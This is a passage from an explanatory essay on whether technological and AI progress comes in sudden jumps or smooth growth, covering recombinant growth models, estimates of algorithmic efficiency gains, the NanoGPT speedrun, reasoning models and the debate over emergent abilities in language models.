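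However, the data record what cooks and companies used, not what they needed. A cook without cayenne can use chili powder, and a company without one database can buy another. Fink and colleagues count the product as impossible in both cases, so they probably overstate how much a missing component limits what people can make. They also assume a fixed list of all possible products, much as a game designer does.

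Ready-made components can also either help or hinder innovation. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) illustrates this with three children who each scoop the same number of Lego pieces from a box. Eve has ordinary bricks. Frank has glued together pieces that often go together, such as wheels and axles, and he makes the most toys. Grace has also glued together pieces that only occasionally go together, such as baseplates and doors, and she makes the fewest because she keeps running out of loose bricks. So an organization that can hold only a limited number of components may be able to make less after adding the wrong ones.

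### Why combinations explode, and why growth doesn't

If useful combinations become components themselves, the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of components. Weitzman (1998) built a theory of economic growth on this fact in *Recombinant Growth*. He compared research to the way an agricultural station crosses existing plants to get better ones.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example that starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs, and assumes that 1% of pairs are useful. Testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The next round has 149 ideas and 6,076 untried pairs, which yield 61 more. The total reaches about 320 ideas after three rounds, 600 after four, 1,900 after five, and more than 17,000 after six.

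The same rule applied throughout, with the same 1% success rate, so no breakthrough set off the explosion in the sixth round, though the totals alone might suggest one. An explosion of progress is therefore poor evidence that somebody has unlocked an especially important node.

This pattern fits the long run of history, in which incomes barely grew for many centuries and then took off. It doesn't fit the last hundred years, during which income per person in the richest economies has grown at a fairly steady rate. Weitzman's explanation is that testing ideas costs money. If each test cost \$1 million, the US economy of 2020, at \$21 trillion, could have paid for 21 million tests. That would cover every untried pair through the first six rounds of the example, but the seventh round would have about 153 million.

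Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, put Weitzman's argument into formulas. Let $H$ be the number of untried combinations and $R$ the total spent on research, so that each combination gets $R/H$. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a combination works out, which rises with the money spent on it. Then

$$\text{new useful ideas} = H \cdot \pi\left(\frac{R}{H}\right)$$

When $H$ is huge, each combination gets very little money, and for very small amounts the probability is roughly proportional to the money, so $\pi(R/H) \approx cR/H$ for some constant $c$. Multiplying by $H$ gives about $cR$ new ideas, so the number of new ideas doubles when the research budget doubles but no longer depends on the number of possible combinations.

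Weitzman's model probably poses the most serious problem for the tree as a picture of mature technology. In the model, after a certain point almost every combination within reach is already unlocked but untried. Knowing that a prerequisite was complete would then help us little in predicting when the next step will arrive. It would matter more who had the money to take that step and whether they chose the right combination to fund.

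### How separate inventions add up to a smooth curve

Weitzman counts useful ideas, but ideas also differ in quality. The light bulb was valuable mainly because it was better than a candle, not because it gave people a second source of light. Jones therefore models the quality of the best available idea, and shows that discrete inventions can produce smooth growth.

With $K$ ingredients, each of which a recipe can include or leave out, there are $2^K$ possible recipes. Most are bad, like the "chicken ice cream" that the economist George Akerlof joked about. Suppose each recipe's quality is a random draw from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The probability that a recipe's quality exceeds $x$ is then $e^{-x}$, which falls quickly as $x$ rises.

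Among $M$ recipes, the expected number with a quality above $x$ is $Me^{-x}$. This equals 1 when $x = \ln M$, so the best recipe should have a quality of about $\ln M$. (Its average is slightly higher, by about 0.58.) Putting in $M = 2^K$ gives

$$\text{best quality} \approx \ln(2^K) = K \ln 2 \approx 0.69K$$

| Ingredients | Recipes | Quality of the best recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 |
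| 20 | about 1 million | 13.9 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 27.7 |

As ingredients are added, the number of possible recipes explodes, but better ones become harder to find at a rate that exactly offsets this, so doubling the ingredients doubles the quality of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does that quality, which is roughly the steady growth economists set out to explain.

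A single product still improves in jumps. Adding an ingredient doubles the number of recipes, and the best one is equally likely to be in the old half or the new half, so there is a 50% chance of no improvement. Improvements average about 1.4 however high the level already is, so an average improvement is a fifth of the level at 10 ingredients but a twentieth at 40. Jones also averages over a very large number of products, each with its own draws, which removes the randomness. A chart of one product could therefore rise in steps while a chart of the whole economy rose smoothly, even though both showed the same inventions.

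This depends on two assumptions. One is that the draws are independent. But recipes that share ingredients probably resemble each other. A new ingredient such as electricity might improve thousands of products at once, and then averaging wouldn't remove the jump. Jones leaves this problem for later work, though he expects similar results if the resemblance fades quickly enough.

The other assumption is that outstanding recipes are very rare. If recipe quality follows a normal distribution, growth is still steady but half as fast. With a lognormal distribution, which produces more extreme values, growth keeps accelerating. With a Pareto distribution, which produces even more of them, each new ingredient multiplies the quality of the best recipe. With a typical setting, going from 10 ingredients to 40 would improve it about 33,000 times instead of 4 times. So whether combination leads to smooth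 progress or sudden jumps depends on how much better the rare excellent idea is than the merely good one.

Jones tests this indirectly. If most improvements are small, steady growth requires more and more of them, whereas if improvements are large, a constant flow is enough. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which favors large improvements. But in 2019 the US granted 390,000 patents, including those to foreign inventors. A separate measure of "breakthrough" patents rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. Jones thinks the evidence favors small improvements. It leans that way, but changes in patent law make the counts hard to compare, and the breakthrough measure rose very unevenly.

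### Who tests all the recipes?

The obvious objection to Jones's model is that nobody could test a trillion recipes. Going from 40 ingredients to 41 would add another trillion. If every test costs money, the number of tests can grow only as fast as research budgets do. Suppose researchers can afford to double the total number of recipes tested every ten years. Each doubling adds about 0.69 to the quality of the best recipe, so quality would rise by the same amount every decade and its percentage growth rate would fall toward zero.

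Jones replies that people can dismiss most bad combinations at a glance. Chess has an astronomical number of possible lines of play, yet grandmasters often choose the same move as a computer that searches billions of positions. He also quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations never enter the inventor's mind. On this view, only promising ideas take up research time, and their number grows slowly enough for researchers to keep up.

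That may be true of chess, which has fixed rules and centuries of recorded games. It's less clear that anyone can dismiss bad ideas so easily in a new field, where nobody knows yet what a good one looks like. Weitzman's favorite example is Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials for the filament of his light bulb. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that 266 ideas already have about as many possible combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, and the US patent system has more than 150,000 detailed categories.

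The same article describes a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl in which, as the possibilities multiply, researchers become less able to search them, so progress slows without ever stopping. In their model, AI can help indefinitely by pointing researchers to existing knowledge they would otherwise have missed. It could also search fields too large for human minds, but they argue that this would work only for a while, because any field will eventually have too many components for even a superintelligent system to search every combination.

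## Have AI's advances come from a few big inventions or many small ones?

Jones's smooth growth comes partly from averaging over many products. A language model is a single product, so the effect of a big invention should be visible in the data. Researchers have looked for such effects by measuring how much the compute needed to train a model of a given quality has fallen. Nearly every recent invention looks minor in small models, but in large ones two changes seem to account for most of the progress.

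### How fast methods have improved

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed for a fixed result. If a new method reaches the same pretraining loss with half the compute, it has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 2. Gains multiply, so two 10× improvements make a total gain of 100×, and each gets half the credit. An invention with a gain of $g$ therefore gets $\ln g / \ln G$ of the credit for a total gain of $G$.

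The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law to them, with one addition. In place of a model's real parameters $N$ and text $D$, they used "effective" amounts that grow with the year of publication $Y$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y - Y_0)}$$

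Here $Y_0$ is a reference year, and the fitted constants $a$ and $b$ measure how quickly methods improved. A newer model performs like an older one that is larger and was trained on more text. According to the fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000×.

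The formula assumes that methods improve at a constant rate, so it would show steady progress, as if from a long series of inventions, even if there had been a jump in a particular year. Ho and colleagues did test whether the rate changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Only the 2017 cutoff made a pronounced difference, and they did not consider it strong evidence of a drastic speedup.

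Ho and colleagues also estimated the effect of the transformer separately. Researchers at Google introduced this design in 2017, and most of today's language models use it. Earlier designs such as the LSTM (long short-term memory network) read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to look back directly at all the earlier tokens, and it learns which of them matter. Ho and colleagues put its gain at 7.2×, though anything from 3× to 46× was consistent with the data. That is about 20% of the total progress, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. On this estimate, the transformer was a big invention, but most of the progress came from elsewhere.

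Anson Ho has since become much less confident in these numbers. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he accepts that the method wrongly treats all laboratories as equally good at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this error, growth could be up to nine times slower than estimated, an argument Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

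### Taking the inventions out again

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000×. They took a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) and the method for encoding word order. Most of the swaps less than doubled the compute needed.

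Restoring all of the improvements together, including the switch from an LSTM, gave only a 7.9× gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×, so their effects must partly overlap. Adding published estimates for untested improvements still left the total below 100×.

To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9× at a fairly high loss to 29× at a lower one. This happens when loss falls faster with compute for one design than for the other. Suppose the reducible part of the loss is $uC^{-p}$ for an LSTM and $vC^{-q}$ for a transformer. The gain $f$ is the number for which a transformer with compute $C/f$ matches an LSTM with compute $C$:

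$$uC^{-p} = v\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-q} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(C) = \left(\frac{u}{v}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,1 - p/q}$$

If $p$ and $q$ are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If $p$ is 80% of $q$ (an invented figure), the gain grows as $C^{0.2}$, so a million times more compute makes the gain about 16 times larger.

Extending the measured lines to the training budgets of 2023 gives this breakdown:

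| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The advance in the second row corrected a mistake. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of a growing budget on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow at the same rate. The earlier advice did little harm at the sizes Kaplan's group had tested, and the waste appeared only as models grew. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that nobody corrected the mistake sooner partly for this reason and partly because the training runs needed to notice it were expensive.

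The gain from an invention can therefore keep growing for years. Byrnes points out that if everyone had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only increased the size of their training runs, the method Ho used would still record rapid algorithmic progress, because the gain from transformers would grow each year. So a single discrete invention can produce a smooth curve of progress when training budgets rise steadily.

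The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each token. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always 2× that of ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress on that baseline is zero.

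These results rest on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ operations, about five orders of magnitude short of the largest budgets in the analysis, so a small error in the slopes would change the totals a lot. Developers have also spent years learning to train large transformers well and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so the comparison may be unfair to LSTMs. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930×, twice the current one, but the share from the two scale-dependent changes fell only from 89% to 88% between versions. This makes the share more believable than the total, though both versions use the same approach.

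The breakdown also leaves out training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined a published model design from each year from 2019 to 2025 with a public collection of text from each year. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, better text was worth 12× and better designs 3.7×. The text improved through scraping more of the web and filtering it more cleverly, which doesn't look much like a single invention. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from better text without the newest design.

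But these were small training runs, and Patel and Han warn against concluding that design work was unimportant. They think its main contribution was to make very large runs possible by preventing failures such as unstable training or running out of memory. A measure of efficiency misses this because it compares only runs that work.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun documents improvements one at a time. Contestants train a model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest run holds the record. Each record comes with its code and a description of what changed.

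In April, METR (2026) analyzed the 77 records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. Training time had fallen from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup. The average record therefore cut the time by only about 4%.

With help from an AI coding assistant, METR graded each record by how hard its idea would have been to think of. "Shallow" ideas included upgrading a software library or changing a setting. "Moderate" ones required expertise to adapt something existing. Together, these two groups produced a speedup of about 21×, and deeper ideas contributed a further 1.5× or so. The only "breakthrough" was an optimizer called Muon, which the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

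However, a shallow contribution can rely on a deep invention. One record improved the speed by 30% when its author switched to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention efficiently. The tool's developers had done most of the work. Techniques that contestants imported directly from papers or libraries account for 6.7× of the speedup, adapted techniques for 3.0×, and ideas that originated in the contest for 1.6×. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was original, compared with a third of the later ones, presumably because there was less left to borrow.

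*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contestant's account of this later period, lists 16 changes that cut the record from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Each saved between half a second and 4 seconds. One changed the number of certain adjustable values from 64 to 56 or 72, which made training faster for reasons nobody fully understood. The contestant advises testing many ideas quickly, and says the best way to have a good idea is to have 20 bad ones first.

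The official history omits those bad ideas because it lists only successes. The company Prime Intellect had AI agents work on a version of the contest and published logs from about 10,000 runs, so the 77 records may represent a huge number of attempts. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to find new ideas and relied on human records to keep improving.

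Contestants also start with a transformer and can't change the training text, so the contest shows how people refine an existing design and is a poor place to look for big inventions. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Gundlach found that none of the improvements clearly grew more valuable with scale. He also found that progress at this size has averaged about 1.6× a year since GPT-2 in 2019, close to what his group's experiments had suggested for small models. He interprets the long list of modest records as support for the view that a few great algorithms drive progress at large scale.

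Even small improvements don't arrive on a regular schedule. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that speedrun progress nearly stopped between January and August 2025 and then resumed. The chess program Stockfish has improved more steadily, gaining about 50 rating points a year from software alone since 2013. By contrast, mathematicians had by 1990 made most of their progress in reducing the number of operations theoretically needed to multiply large matrices, and six improvements since 2010 have hardly lowered that number. A long run of small gains may mean that people are working on a problem whose big ideas are already in use.

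### Is AI progress lumpy?

The economist Robin Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if it comes in a few large packages instead of many small ones. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* (2018), he discusses the concern that a team that found a big enough lump could get far ahead of everyone else. He thinks this is unlikely, because research on innovation generally finds that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and he sees no reason for AI to be different.

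Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could improve very suddenly, offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. DeepMind's Go program learned by playing, without using human knowledge of the game, and became stronger than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

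Hanson also proposed a test using citations. If we divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, most fields show nearly the same distribution. Lumpier research should produce lumpier citations, so if machine learning research is unusually lumpy, its citations should be too. He predicted they wouldn't be.

This is a weak test, as he partly recognized. Citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, in which case citation patterns would look alike in every field even if the sizes of the advances differed. Even a perfect match would show only that progress in machine learning is as lumpy as in other fields, which could be lumpy too.

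The efficiency data are more direct evidence, and they support Hanson's claim that most inventions are small. Most of the ones that Gundlach and colleagues tested improved efficiency by less than 2×, and almost all of the speedrun's gains were small. But Hanson seems to be wrong that small inventions account for most of the value, at least in the design of large models. If the extrapolation is even roughly correct, the transformer contributed more than all the other listed changes combined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a similar mixture inside AI companies, with frequent gains of about 1.2×, occasional gains of 2× and rare ones of 10×. About 13 of the small gains, multiplied together, equal one of the rare ones.

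That doesn't prove there was a sudden leap of the kind that worried Hanson's opponents. The transformer's advantage was smaller at 2017 budgets than at 2023 budgets, so developers gained much of it only through larger training runs. Google also published the design, so its competitors could use it.

How lumpy the record looks also depends on what counts as one invention. Translation researchers were already using attention in 2014, and other parts of the transformer came from work on image recognition and on training deep networks. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) combined these parts and removed the step-by-step reading that earlier designs relied on. Someone could reasonably draw the transformer as one large node or as several small ones, and that choice would change the answer to Hanson's question.

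A commenter on Hanson's post raised another difficulty. Many small improvements went into the first atomic bomb, and none of them produced a nuclear explosion on its own. Together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons. Methods can therefore improve in small steps while the result appears all at once.

### From chain-of-thought prompting to reasoning models

An idea can also be simple and distinct but take years to have its full effect. One example is the idea behind reasoning models, that a model should write out intermediate steps before it answers. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that including a few worked solutions in a prompt made large models much better at arithmetic word problems. This technique, which they called chain-of-thought prompting, needed no extra training but did little for small models. A few months later, other researchers found that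 just adding "Let's think step by step" also helped.

The next change was to train models on their own reasoning. Also in 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write solutions to problems, kept those that reached the right answer, trained the model on them, and repeated the process. Over the next two years, researchers tried other approaches, such as rewarding each correct step or searching through many partial solutions.

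In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a fairly simple method for training such a model. DeepSeek rewarded a model mainly for correct final answers, and the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70% during training. DeepSeek also reported that rewarding individual steps and searching through partial solutions had not worked well.

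A tech tree would need a date for "reasoning", but several are plausible. The idea was already public and useful in 2022, and by late 2024 it had become a new kind of product. There may also have been intermediate stages that outsiders couldn't see. A commenter in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out before o1, was so good at software engineering that people suspected reinforcement learning had helped, even though the model didn't write out long reasoning.

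The usual measure of algorithmic progress misses most of this history. Ho and colleagues left out chain-of-thought prompting because it improves a model after pretraining. Byrnes puts reasoning among the advances that efficiency can't really capture. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models is equivalent to a 10× increase in pretraining compute, but these models cost more to run because they write so much before answering. Their effect is easier to see in what models can do, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links them to faster progress on three of four measures of ability.

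## Do abilities appear suddenly as models are scaled up?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but its abilities don't always track its loss. GPT-3's arithmetic improved with scale in a way that looks a lot like an unlock. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a large jump in arithmetic between the second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, and the largest, with 175 billion. The largest could reliably add and subtract two-digit numbers and could usually do the same with three-digit numbers.

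### The claim of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of similar cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted it. In the paper's charts, performance stays close to random guessing up to a certain scale and then rises well above chance. For example, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

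Another example shows how hard it is to guess what an ability requires. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it, and its developers suspected that the basic design was at fault and suggested training a differently designed model of similar size. Google's PaLM, a much larger model with the same basic design, later passed. A tech tree drawn in 2020 that made a new design a prerequisite for this ability would have been wrong.

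Wei and colleagues didn't think that each ability appears at a fixed scale, since better training data might produce it with less compute. They also raised what became the main objection to their claim. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide gradual improvement. On six of their tasks, even among the small models that scored near the bottom, larger ones were better at predicting the right answer. But Wei and colleagues considered this explanation incomplete, partly because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only had to choose among a few options.

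### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed the objection into a theory and tested it. Suppose an answer is $L$ tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability $p^L$. For a ten-token answer:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Chance that all ten are correct |
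|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than one correct token per answer, but it raises the exact-match score by 55 percentage points.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row has a 90% chance of scoring zero, so it would seem to lack the ability completely.

Gaps between model sizes also make the rise look more sudden. Let $\ell = -\ln p$ be the loss per token, so that the exact-match score for an answer of $L$ tokens is $e^{-L\ell}$. Raising the score from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold fall in $\ell$, however long the answer is. If $\ell$ falls as a power of model size, a longer answer therefore moves the rise to larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic scale of model size. The curve is S-shaped and possibly wide, but it looks like a sudden jump if there are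 few models to plot. When Schaeffer and colleagues did their tests, outsiders could use four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next.

They asked these four models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match scores jumped as the models got larger, but the same outputs improved steadily when they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

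Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that supplied many of the published examples. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or choosing the right option. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The researchers also created an emergent ability on purpose, using image-compressing networks that improved smoothly with size. When they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff, the improvement appeared as a jump.

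This explains many of the published examples, though Schaeffer and colleagues were careful not to claim that language models can't have emergent abilities. Partial credit also has problems. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines a task in which models unscramble words. The token-by-token score improves at first and then levels off, and it is only weakly related to how many words the models get right. Even a perfect forecast of that score would therefore be little help in predicting when models start solving the puzzles.

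### When only a perfect result counts

The right scoring rule depends on what the answer is for. If a model translates nine out of ten sentences in a letter correctly, the reader still learns most of what it says. But a bank account number with nine out of ten digits correct is useless, and a mathematical proof with one false step doesn't establish its conclusion.

Whether an ability appears suddenly also depends on whether anyone corrects the model's output. If one line in ten of a model's code is wrong, a programmer who reviews the code can fix that line, so each improvement in the model saves a little time. If the same model works unsupervised, one bad line may break the whole program, so the ability can appear suddenly once errors become rare enough.

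All-or-nothing scoring matters most for long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked how many steps a model can complete without a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of completing $H$ steps is $p^H$. Setting this equal to the success rate $s$ that the user requires gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with an accuracy of 0.99 per step has even odds of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one with an accuracy of 0.999 has even odds at about 690 steps. For a 90% chance of success, the task can be only about 10 or 105 steps long, respectively.

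When the accuracy on each step, $p$, is close to 1, a model has even odds of completing a job of about $0.69/(1-p)$ steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. This relationship has no threshold, and one appears only when the job's length is fixed. On a 500-step job, a model with an accuracy of 0.99 succeeds less than 1% of the time, while a model with 0.999 succeeds 61% of the time. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would look trivial, a rise from 99% to 99.9%.

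The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the model never corrects a mistake. To test what happens in practice, Sinha and colleagues gave models a long list of five-letter words, each with a number. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, partly because its accuracy on each turn got worse as it went on.

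One reason was that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, which Sinha and colleagues showed by planting errors in the record of earlier turns. Larger models were no more resistant to this, but reasoning models didn't have the problem. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, couldn't do even four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning version, R1, did more than 100. GPT-5, the best model the team tested in 2025, did more than 2,100. The difference between V3 and R1 is a real jump in ability, but it came from a new training method and from writing more before answering, not from a larger model.

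The formula underestimates the chance of success for an agent that checks its work and repairs mistakes. Such an agent might finish a long job even if it often gets individual steps wrong.

### Jumps that remain under partial credit

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claimed jump is more convincing if it remains when researchers change the scoring rule, the prompt and the selection of test questions, and if they can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

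Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found thresholds that remained when they changed the scoring rule. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as pretraining loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of school mathematics problems in each language), models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. The two exams showed the same threshold when Du and colleagues instead scored the probability the models gave the right answer, which allows partial credit.

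The threshold depended on loss and not directly on size. Models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters followed the same curve, and scores did not jump at the threshold. This result combines the two pictures, because the ability is absent before the threshold, as on a tech tree, but improves gradually after it.

The bend on the exams may also come from their multiple-choice format. To do well, a model needs both to know the material and to answer in the required format, and earlier research had suggested that learning the format produces the jump. This can't explain the results on the mathematics problems, which weren't multiple-choice.

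Researchers have also seen sharp changes while training a single model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes one that happens between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which for a large model is in the first 1–2%. During this period, models form "induction heads", small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Models also suddenly become much better at using information from earlier in a text, and the case is unusually convincing because induction heads provide a mechanism for this improvement.

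Reinforcement learning can produce even sharper changes. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to solve puzzles adapted from an old computer game by writing programs in a language they had invented. Before this training, the model failed every puzzle in 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions didn't work because there were none to reward, so they first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. The model improved for about 100 training steps and then stalled. They switched to rewarding only complete solutions, and for about 450 more steps the model succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

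The all-or-nothing rule was part of the training, so this jump can't be an artifact of how the researchers graded the finished model. A program that was almost right earned no reward, so the model couldn't learn from it. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically for training on tasks of increasing length, with a long stretch of almost no reward followed by rapid mastery. But both results concern a single training run on fairly narrow tasks. Customers see only finished models, which could still improve smoothly from one to the next.

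### The same training run, with different luck

Charts of emergent abilities usually show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each size. These differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

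At many sizes, the models split into two groups, with few in between. Some had learned a method that also worked for longer numbers, and the others mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models and the average score rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups still appeared when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error.

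They found the same split in a real language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, then retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, 80 times with different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some models scored close to zero because they never learned to give a valid answer, while the rest did at least as well as guessing. With more than 20% MMLU questions, all 80 models learned to give valid answers. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B did so consistently at 10%. Training loss varied only slightly between seeds and showed no split.

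Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's chance of acquiring a skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing model sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size will probably see the skill appear suddenly, but the size at which it appears is largely luck. There is about a 25% chance that the skill will appear and then vanish in a larger model. On a tech tree, this would be like the dice in Intelligence Rising, except that the roll would decide what a finished model can do rather than when a team completes its research.

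Having enough layers was also something like a strict prerequisite. Models with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide Zhao and colleagues made them. Some runs succeeded as soon as the models had enough layers, but most succeeded only at much larger sizes. Someone who had trained only one model at each size would therefore probably have overestimated the minimum size needed.

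These experiments used small models or retrained parts of them, because training a large model 80 times would cost far too much. Nobody knows how often the split occurs in the largest models.

### A smooth curve made of small steps

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that even if models acquire some skills suddenly, their loss falls smoothly because the curve is the sum of many small jumps. In this theory, what a model learns consists of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, each of which it either has or lacks, and it learns the most useful ones first. How often each skill is needed in text follows a power law, with a few common skills and a very long tail of rare ones.

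Number the skills from the most to the least common. The chance that predicting a given token requires skill $k$ is

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

for some positive constant $\alpha$. Suppose that each skill lowers the loss by the same amount whenever a token requires it. After a model has learned the first $n$ skills, the loss it could still remove comes only from the skills it lacks:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

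If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the model's size $N$, so this part of the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. That is the same form as the size term in the usual scaling law, even though every skill is all-or-nothing.

With $\alpha = 0.4$, learning twice as many skills removes 24% of the remaining reducible loss. Predicting text requires the thousandth skill about 16,000 times less often than the first, so the jump from learning it would be invisible on a chart of average loss.

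Michaud and colleagues checked that this can happen by training small networks on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed such a power law. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, and different puzzles at different network sizes, while the average loss fell smoothly. This resembles Jones's model of economic growth, except that the averaging happens within a single product.

The pattern is less clear in real language models. In the Pythia family, the loss on some tokens drops at one particular model size, but on most tokens it falls over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on many skills at once. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a sudden drop can be attributed to one skill and a gradual decline to several.

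Later work has found some of the hidden jumps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits a model's training loss by example and by direction of change in the model's parameters. In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, this revealed the skill of carrying a digit, which the loss on individual examples alone did not reveal. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that models learn English subject–verb agreement in a series of hidden breakthroughs, each covering a longer gap between subject and verb than the last.

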